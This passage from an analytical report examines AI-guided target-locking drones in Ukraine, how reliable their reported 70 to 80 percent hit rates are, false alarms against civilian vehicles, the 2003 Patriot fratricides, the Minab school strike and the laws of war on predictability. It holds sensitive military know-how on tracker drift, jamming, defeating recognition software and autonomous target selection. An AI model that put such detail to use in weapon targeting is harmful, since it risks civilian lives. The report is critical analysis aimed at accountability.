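| Steer | The flight controls turn the weapon towards the object | Usually conventional software |
| Strike or abort | The weapon hits, misses or breaks off | A fixed rule, or a person if the radio link still works |

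Following the target and steering the weapon form a control loop, like the one for the pressure vessel. The camera takes an image, the software locates the target in it, the flight controls correct the weapon's course, and the camera takes the next image. An error can reinforce itself, because a weapon that turns towards the wrong patch of ground puts that patch in the middle of its next image.

The simplest trackers need no trained model. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, explains that basic systems follow contrast, such as a dark truck on a pale road. More advanced ones use trained models to tell types of object apart, which helps them stay on a partly hidden target.

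Some systems mix the two. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for the American think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes one by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

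A target's appearance changes during the attack. A truck looks different from behind than from the side, and it fills more of the image as the drone approaches. Software that compares each image with its first picture of the truck may lose the truck when it turns. If the software updates the picture as it goes, small errors can add up until it is following a shadow or the next vehicle.

Drift may have caused a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, to miss its target in combat footage from January 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Other faults might look the same on video.

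Kostiuk and colleagues write that VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, is reliable in the final phase of an attack because its algorithms are deterministic. Their source is the system's maker, and the conclusion doesn't follow. A deterministic algorithm is only guaranteed to give the same result when it gets the same video, and no two attacks produce the same video. Nobody can predict how smoke or dust will change the contrast.

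According to CSIS, a pilot using VGI-9 can still make small corrections after the lock if the radio link survives. The pilot chooses the target, but if the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the targeted tank.

### Following a target and selecting one

Automatic target recognition software classifies objects in sensor data as kinds of target. It may only draw boxes around vehicles for a pilot to choose from. If the weapon, once activated, can instead select a vehicle, lock on to it and attack without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon system. The two versions may differ by only a few lines of software, so an observer on the ground couldn't tell them apart.

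Selecting a target is harder than tracking one. A tracker looks for an object that looked almost the same in the previous image, a fraction of a second earlier. Recognition software has to classify an object that it may never have processed before, and that may be under a net, covered in snow or freshly painted. This exposes it to distribution shift, which a simple tracker largely avoids.

Distance also makes recognition harder. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,000 pixels wide. From a kilometre away, each image covers a width of about 1,155 metres, so a six-metre truck is only five pixels long. From 100 metres away, it is 52 pixels long. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels in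 size.

A correct classification may also not be enough, because recognizing a vehicle as a minivan doesn't show who is inside it. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian recognition system can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery.

### Older weapons on the same scale

Weapons that follow or select targets are much older than modern machine learning:

| Weapon | Who or what picks the object | What the weapon follows | What people can do afterwards |
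|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile, in use since the 1950s | A pilot or soldier | Heat from an aircraft | Usually nothing |
| Ship defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, in automatic mode | Fixed rules about speed and course | Radar echoes from an incoming missile | Switch the gun off, if there is time |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy | A match with known types of radar signal | The radar's own signal | Usually nothing |

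A heat-seeking missile follows heat but cannot identify its source, so the pilot identifies the aircraft. Because a burning flare also gives off heat, it can draw the missile away.

The gun and the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects a radar, both select targets. People decide when to switch on the gun or where to send the munition, but nobody approves the particular missile the gun fires at or the radar the munition attacks. Both weapons can therefore meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system without using machine learning.

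Engineers can write down a targeting rule such as "approaching the ship at more than a certain speed", trace it through the code and test it, much as they can with R1 for the pressure vessel. A weapon that follows such rules is fairly predictable, though not necessarily safe, since friendly aircraft have matched them with fatal results. A drone that uses a camera to identify trucks has no comparable rule.

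Autonomy and unpredictability are separate problems. The ship's gun selects its own targets, but it does so by rules that people can read. A drone with a learned tracker may behave unpredictably even while following a target that a person chose.

### Why drones in Ukraine need a lock

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link, which often fails during the final approach.

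Drones lock on to targets mainly because of jamming. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, so the pilot loses control just before the drone arrives. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds. In that time, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

The pilot selects the target from outside the jammed area, and software on board the drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres without a radio link, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 4 to 36 seconds.

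The software can also serve as a backup. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal.

Fibre-optic cable is the main alternative. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that jammers can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025, when they were having trouble with software guidance.

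### Where the figure of 70 to 80 percent comes from

The best-known estimate of how well this works is Bondar's. Her CSIS study gives several success rates:

| Who or what flies the final approach | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Pilots of small, low-cost drones, in most missions | 10–15% |
| Pilots, in the comparison with software | 10–20% |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Software | 70–80% |

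CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is correct if the starting point is 20 percent. Starting from 10 percent, it would be seven- to eightfold, and compared with highly skilled pilots it would be only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. Software therefore helps beginners far more than experts, which matters to an army short of trained pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

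CSIS bases the figures on agreement among several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies. These people build and fly the drones, so their opinion deserves some weight. But the companies benefit from a high number, and agreement is weaker evidence than a count of strikes. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* also mentions an 80 percent hit rate, but as something the new drones could achieve "if successful".

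CSIS also says that one or two drones with the software can do a job that used to take eight or nine. This fits the success rates, since a unit needs an average of about eight attempts per hit at 12 percent and about 1.3 at 75 percent. The agreement gives some support to both sets of figures, but they may come from the same people's impressions.

A fair comparison would need similar pilots attacking similar targets in similar weather, some with the software and some without. Otherwise, drones with the software may do better because they went to better units, or to units facing weaker jamming.

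The success rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose soldiers launch 100 drones, and 40 crash or lose their signal before anyone can lock on to a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 of them hit. The success rate is then 75 percent if people count locks, but 45 percent if they count launches. The phrase "target engagement success rate", which CSIS uses, could describe either.

A drone that hits its target doesn't necessarily destroy it. The drones reach what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", which CSIS explains as probably hitting a tank or trench but not necessarily at its weakest point. A strike that breaks a tank's track and one that burns out the tank could both count as successes.

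Hit rates can also fall quickly when an enemy adapts. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent under Russian electronic warfare in 2023. Camera guidance is not vulnerable in the same way, but an enemy can use smoke, decoys and paint against it. A success rate from early 2025 may therefore be of little use for predicting the rate in late 2026, which could be higher or lower.

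### A module that pays for itself

The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. If an ordinary drone costs $500 (an invented figure) and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. If adding a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800.

But the module adds only a fifth to the cost of the drone, so it would pay for itself once the hit rate reached 18 percent. An army could sensibly buy it even if the published success rates were badly exaggerated. Wide use is therefore good evidence that the software raises the hit rate, but weak evidence that it triples or quadruples it.

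### What the sceptics found

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, however, found in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale, and called promises of an immediate revolution premature.

A Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing such drones told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". Guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly long distances. Quadcopters, the small four-propeller drones common at the front, had trouble getting close enough to a target to use the guidance and following targets that moved. Their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

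CSIS had reported almost the opposite three months earlier. It put recognition range at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, and said VGI-9 could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The two reports may describe different drones and cameras, and both rely heavily on what manufacturers and soldiers said. The institute's complaints about quadcopters come mainly from one manufacturer, so they are no better measured than the 70 to 80 percent figure.

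The reports differ less on scale. According to CSIS, Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000, or about one in 200, were AI-enhanced. Even if the software works well on those drones, it could make little difference to the war as a whole.

### How far use had spread by late 2026

Bondar estimated in early 2025 that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy that year, according to Breaking Defense. The estimate does not show how many AI-guided drones Ukraine received.

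Use grew quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the first large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025. In 2026 the software spread to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which that spring began attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. Ukraine builds millions of small drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, counting those with and without the software. The institute's finding about scale was therefore out of date within about a year, although nobody seems to have published a reliable count of drones with the software.

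Russia also uses the technology. The institute reported in June 2025 that Russian developers had started serial production of Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator chooses it. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both armies were using AI-powered drones and President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

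### Does any weapon there select its own target?

Claims about autonomous weapons conflict partly because people use the word "autonomous" differently. CSIS notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon system, and that Ukrainians often apply the term to any drone that can navigate or aim by itself. A company may advertise a drone as "autonomous" even if the drone only follows a truck that its pilot selected.

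In March 2025, CSIS found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War described reports of a Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six and detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day as a test. The institute still considered such abilities limited.

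Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in early 2026 and concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a human pilot. One interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, partly disagreed. He said both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely.

By June, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing something close to it. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the ministry explains that an operator flies a middle-strike drone to a chosen area, where software takes over, recognises military equipment, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. The account includes no step where a person approves the particular target. If the drones work this way, they are autonomous weapon systems within an area a person has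 chosen, much like the radar-hunting munition.

The best-documented Russian case is from July 6, 2026, when a small winged drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, reports that a New York Times analysis called it Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Ukrainian officials found that the drone had a small computer where an antenna would normally be. The drone could search for a type of object, probably propane tanks here, then lock on and attack.

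The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering by radio at the end, but it doesn't show that software picked the target, because an operator could have entered a fixed position before launch. The software is better evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. They also examined wreckage from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

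All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and most of the coverage repeats one newspaper's investigation. Still, recovered code is stronger evidence than a company's claim. It seems likely that by late 2026 Russia had used weapons that selected their own targets, and Ukraine probably had too.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but plausibly could within a few years. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when they do. Both sides say that a commander chooses among the options their battle-management software presents, but Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true.

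### What a hit rate leaves out

A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches the object it is following, not how often that object was the right one. When a pilot chooses the target, how often that choice is right depends partly on how well the pilot can identify a vehicle in poor-quality video. When software chooses, it depends partly on the software's false alarms and on what else is nearby.

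Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 20 of them are military. Recognition software marks 90 percent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 2 percent of the civilian ones:

| | Vehicles on the road | Marked as targets | Hit, at a 75% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 20 | 18 | about 14 |
| Civilian | 980 | about 20 | about 15 |

The drones hit three quarters of the vehicles they attack, but more than half of the vehicles they hit are civilian. As with the generator alarms, this happens because real targets are rare. The same software would hit no civilian vehicles on a road near the front that civilians no longer use.

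There is very little public information about false alarms in these drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and heat. A member of The Fourth Law's team told WhoWhatWhy that its system can distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank. Neither statement includes an error rate.

The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. His demonstration showed percentages above the vehicles on a screen. Such a percentage is normally the model's own confidence, which may not match how often it is right.

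An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could spot, including tanks in a field. Missed targets frustrate an army but are much less dangerous to bystanders than false alarms. Makers can usually reduce one type of error, while increasing the other, by changing the confidence score the software requires to mark a target.

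Russian forces are painting zebra-like stripes on vehicles to try to cause more errors. Paint that stops software from recognising a truck protects it, but may also lead engineers to retrain the software to accept odder-looking vehicles as targets, which could make it mistake more civilian vehicles for targets.

The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments around the petrol station, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). This would count as a miss in a hit rate, whereas reaching the propane tanks would have counted as a hit whether or not anyone was standing beside them.

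## Why do armed forces accept automated engagement, and what has gone wrong with it?

Armed forces judge target-locking weapons by a different standard from the one engineers apply to airliners. An aircraft maker has to show that a catastrophic failure will almost never happen, but an army buying attack drones mainly wants to know whether the new drone hits more often than the old one. A few dozen test flights can distinguish a 15 percent hit rate from a 75 percent one.

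The case for accepting these weapons rests on four claims: a miss wastes one inexpensive munition, the alternative would fail under jamming, the weapon steers itself for only a few seconds, and a person has usually chosen the target. All four are largely true, but they are mostly about what the army gains or loses, and the results may be different for civilians and friendly troops.

### What the four reasons are worth to a bystander

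A drone that loses its target usually hits a field and costs the army a few hundred dollars, whereas a failure of an airliner's controls can kill its passengers. A higher hit rate may even protect bystanders, because fewer drones go astray. To hit 15 targets at the rates CSIS collected, pilots with a 15 percent hit rate need 100 drones, 85 of which go astray, while software with a 75 percent hit rate needs 20, of which 5 go astray. With the software, the army would have to attack 17 times as many targets before the same number of drones went astray.

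This comparison leaves out the drones that tracked and hit the wrong target, a mistake that better guidance makes more deadly.

A drone without guidance software often crashes when jammed, so even mediocre software is an improvement. Soldiers facing a tank have no equivalent to the safe shutdown of a chemical plant, because a failed attack leaves the tank free to fire at them. For a family in a nearby car, however, an early crash is usually safer. Jamming also stops the pilot from calling off the attack, so armies need the software most when nobody can correct it. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, so armies can sometimes prevent these failures without relying on guidance software.

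The drones in Ukraine steer themselves for about 4 to 36 seconds. Little can change in four seconds, but in 36 seconds a bus at 50 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres, far enough to pull up beside a tank that stood alone when the pilot chose it. The argument that the flight is short also doesn't apply to a drone that searches an area for its own target. The case for automating defensive weapons is stronger, since an incoming missile may leave a ship's crew no time to aim and fire by hand.

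For civilians, the most valuable of the four is that a person has chosen the target, because the software then doesn't have to work out what an object is. But the person's choice is only as good as their information, and some weapons now in use don't rely on a person to choose. The Ukrainian defence ministry says its middle-strike drones mark their own targets.

### A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time

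Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road and 2 percent of them are military. Recognition software flags 99 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ones. This software is much better than the one in the earlier road example.

The software flags 198 of the 200 military vehicles. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 civilian ones, so 98 of the 296 flagged vehicles, or about one in three, are civilian. The result depends heavily on the traffic:

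| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |
| 2% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| 0.2% | about 20 | about 100 | 83% |

The software is the same in every row, and its maker could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy in each. A commander who knows only that figure can't tell whether a flagged vehicle is almost certainly military or probably civilian.

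On the road where 2 percent of vehicles are military, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 4,900 if civilian vehicles were to make up just one in a hundred of those it flags. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take a test on nearly 15,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Such a test is feasible, but its result would hold only for similar roads, weather and cameras, and fighting changes all of these.

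The army could instead have a person approve each flagged vehicle. If the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, in line with HSE's figure for plant operators, and never rejects a real target, the reviewer approves about 10 civilian vehicles along with the 198 military ones. The civilian share falls from 33 percent to just under 5 percent. But a plant operator can check a second gauge, and a reviewer who has only the same blurred image as the software may catch far fewer mistakes.

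### How Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft

Something similar happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software followed written rules. Its radar tracks approaching objects, its computer classifies them, and its missiles shoot them down. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units, mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

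On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the accident to a combination of failures:

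| What went wrong | How it contributed |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, so a descending Tornado fitted them |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| The battery's friendly codes | The battery could check encrypted replies but didn't have the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used |
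| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through another battery's radio |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Flight routes | The return procedures took no account of where the batteries were |

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had followed their rules of engagement and saw nothing on their screen to indicate a mistake. Although there were humans in the loop, they had almost no information independent of the computer.

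Accounts differ on how well prepared the crew was. The Register (2004) quotes a British minister's report that described "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The inquiry summary describes the crew as fully trained, but for generic threats rather than those Iraq was likely to use. The second description suggests a fault in the training, which might well have affected a more experienced crew trained the same way.

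Eleven days later, on April 2, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. He too died instantly. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both incidents. Its public summary mentions one aircraft being mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and one for a ballistic missile. The second was presumably White's. The full report is classified, so much less is public about his death than about the Tornado.

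Patriots did their main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The Defense Science Board thought that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation and crews who trusted the software. But in Iraq the nine missiles came amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

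Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, far lower than the imaginary classifier's false-alarm rate. But two of the eleven objects in these engagements, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. The board similarly noted that with 60 units watching so many flights, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and that even a very rare failure could kill someone.

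Its remedies included more control for operators, better links between air-defence systems, and repairs to the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had also performed poorly in exercises. The last two matter because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power not to fire but lacked a reason to use it. Giving operators a larger role also carries a risk, because a crew that stops to check each track may be too slow when twenty missiles arrive together.

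In a third incident, people made the opposite mistake. An American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery that its own side had mistaken for an enemy missile system.

The Tornado's loss shows that written rules can surprise the people who rely on them. As far as the inquiry could establish, the software applied its criteria to the aircraft as its programmers intended. But the criteria were too broad, so engineers who verified the code against them would have found nothing wrong. They needed to validate the criteria themselves by asking what else in Kuwait's airspace might fly like an anti-radiation missile.

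But written rules made the accident easier to explain. Investigators could read the criteria and conclude that they should have been much tighter. A neural network would have had no written criteria to tighten, so engineers would have had to retrain it and then check that it still recognized real missiles.

### How much harm can a weapon do before someone stops it?

Neither Patriot crew kept firing at friendly aircraft. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, sees this ability to stop as the main safety advantage of keeping a person in the loop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before an operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between failure and correction.

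In his account, people keep effective control of a machine by predicting its behaviour well enough to use it only where it works, and by stepping in when it goes wrong. Once a drone has lost its radio link, nobody can step in, so control depends entirely on prediction. An unpredictable component is therefore a bigger problem in such a drone than in one that a pilot can still turn away.

A small attack drone has fairly low damage potential because it carries one warhead and destroys itself. This supports the claim that a mistake involves only one munition, at least for a single drone. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A ship's gun in automatic mode could do this, although its crew can switch it off.

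Cheap drones pose a different danger, because an army may launch hundreds with the same software. Suppose it launches 100 a night, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, an average of one drone goes wrong each night, and the chance of ten or more going wrong on the same night is less than one in a million. If the drones share a flaw that only fresh snow triggers, and snow falls one night in a hundred, all 100 may work properly for 99 nights and then all fail on the hundredth. The average is still one failure a night, but a commander who watched the first 99 nights would have no warning.

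Real drones would probably fall between these extremes, since each one films a different scene. Scharre worries that many weapons of one type could fail at once and attack their own side, which he calls "mass fratricide". Hacking, an enemy's trick or an ordinary software error could cause this.

His comparison may give people in the loop slightly too much credit. A Patriot crew's approval limited the first mistake to one aircraft, but it did not stop another crew from shooting down a second aircraft eleven days later. Human approval stops one weapon from repeating an error within minutes. Correcting the weakness across a whole force takes an investigation, new instructions and often new software, and until then every crew may trust the same display.

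Scharre also assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions. He thinks armed forces could probably use some autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, for example against military vehicles or under the sea where no civilians are present. He considers the risk manageable for very simple weapons in narrow settings. The risk grows with complexity, because operators find it harder to know the limits of what the weapon can do.

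UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is more pessimistic. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if each part is well made and each operator is careful. Autonomous weapons would probably be both complex, with parts that interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, with no slack to keep a failure in one part from spreading to the next before anybody can intervene.

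That conclusion is limited because it doesn't establish how often these inevitable accidents will happen. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet the FAA and the manufacturers have made fatal accidents extremely rare. But that took decades of investigating crashes and changing designs, and nobody was trying to cause the next failure, whereas an army's enemies do try to cause failures. UNIDIR lists hacking, jamming and false signals among the possible causes of an accident, along with civilian objects that resemble targets and surroundings that change after launch. It also includes a "flash war", in which opposing automatic systems react to each other in ways neither side intended.

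The institute doubts that pairing people with machines is enough to prevent such accidents. Aerospace research has found that more automation can make the operator's job harder. The operator has less to do in normal operation, loses track of what the system is doing, and then has only seconds to work it out when something goes wrong. The Patriot crew's situation was easier in one respect, because they were already watching the track when their minute began.

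UNIDIR also warns in passing that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon may be too narrow if software becomes closely involved in choosing targets and planning strikes before launch. Ten years later, the United States was using such software on a large scale.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports give slightly different numbers.

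American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack. In the first 24 hours, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help.

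The school's site had once been a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to American press reports carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

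Press accounts disagree about how much AI is to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran, but their facts are fairly easy to reconcile. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes the strike to outdated intelligence and cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, as well as to reliance on Palantir's system. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite images with older ones.

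Maven's users may also have misunderstood what it did. 凤凰网 reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, while its users relied on a check it did not include.

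Hazard analysis is meant to find gaps like this one. An engineer who asked what would happen if a target record were seven years out of date might have added a requirement to block the strike until someone had examined a recent image. Software could enforce that rule quite easily, because it would only have to check the image's date, not recognise a school. The rule would still depend on a person looking carefully at the new image, and on commanders not waiving it when they wanted 1,000 targets in a day.

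The Decoder also cites earlier reports that Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No public finding shows whether Claude suggested the school. The old military record could have put the site on a target list without a language model.

The error in the Minab school strike was the choice of target, made before any weapon was guided towards it. A UN fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that a missile had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). On that finding, the weapon went where its planners intended, so the strike would count as a success in a hit rate, and a more accurate missile would not have saved anyone.

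Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", but people can deliberately aim at a building without knowing it is a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

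A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small". The lack of time is a serious concern, but it may not explain Minab. Planners could have prepared much of the first day's list long before the war, and a reviewer with an hour and the same outdated file would probably have approved the school too. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to get a new image or find the analyst's note.

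This kind of error predates AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm and helped brief the Patriot task force, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that the larger danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so the makers of these tools don't build them.

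The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by November 26, 2026, and the public account still depends largely on what officials have told reporters. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck, but by July the administration had not directly accepted blame. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's document had been nearly finished for months and would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Nine months is not unusually long for such an inquiry. Britain took 14 months to publish its summary on the Tornado, and the Defense Science Board's summary came out after 22. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot check how much the staff's reliance on Maven contributed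 to the strike.

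## What do law and policy require of a weapon's predictability?

The laws of war require commanders to foresee roughly what an attack will do to civilians, which is difficult with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. The laws set no maximum failure rate for a weapon and don't mention software. Governments have disagreed at the United Nations for more than a decade about whether the duty to foresee harm is enough or whether unpredictable weapons need their own treaty.

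### What a commander has to foresee

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Applied to a drone that picks its own vehicles, they come to this:

| Duty | What the commander must do | What the commander needs to know about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at military targets | How often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one on this road |
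| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How many people are likely to be near whatever it hits |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | What it will do if the scene changes, and whether anyone can still stop it |

The proportionality rule is worded in terms of "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, so lawyers judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time, not by the result. A commander does not break the rule merely because a missile breaks a fin and hits a house. But a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town may have broken the law even if the weapon happens to hit a tank.

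The Protocol also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. This is the closest existing law comes to a ban on unpredictable weapons, but it concerns a weapon's effects rather than how its software works. Even a fully deterministic homing weapon may be unlawful to use on a busy road. Where only enemy warships are present, an unpredictable one may still have foreseeable effects.

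### What a legal review can establish

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

The government's own lawyers normally do the review. The article doesn't provide for an outside inspector or require the government to publish the result. Unlike an airline, which can't approve its own aircraft, an army can buy a drone that its own ministry has reviewed.

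The test is also easier to pass than it may sound, because a reviewer can approve a weapon for limited use. If its recognition software works well in empty desert and badly in towns, the reviewer can approve it for use only in the desert, which engineers would call its operational domain. The commander then has to notice when a battle has moved outside that domain.

Reviewers of a learned component that picks out tanks can confirm that the model no longer changes, examine its training images and measure its false alarm rate. By the 3/p rule, a test on 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm would support a rate below one in 1,000, for vehicles and weather like those in the test. But reviewers can't trace the model's behaviour to a written definition of a tank, predict which civilian vehicles it will mistake for tanks, or test it against camouflage that doesn't exist yet.

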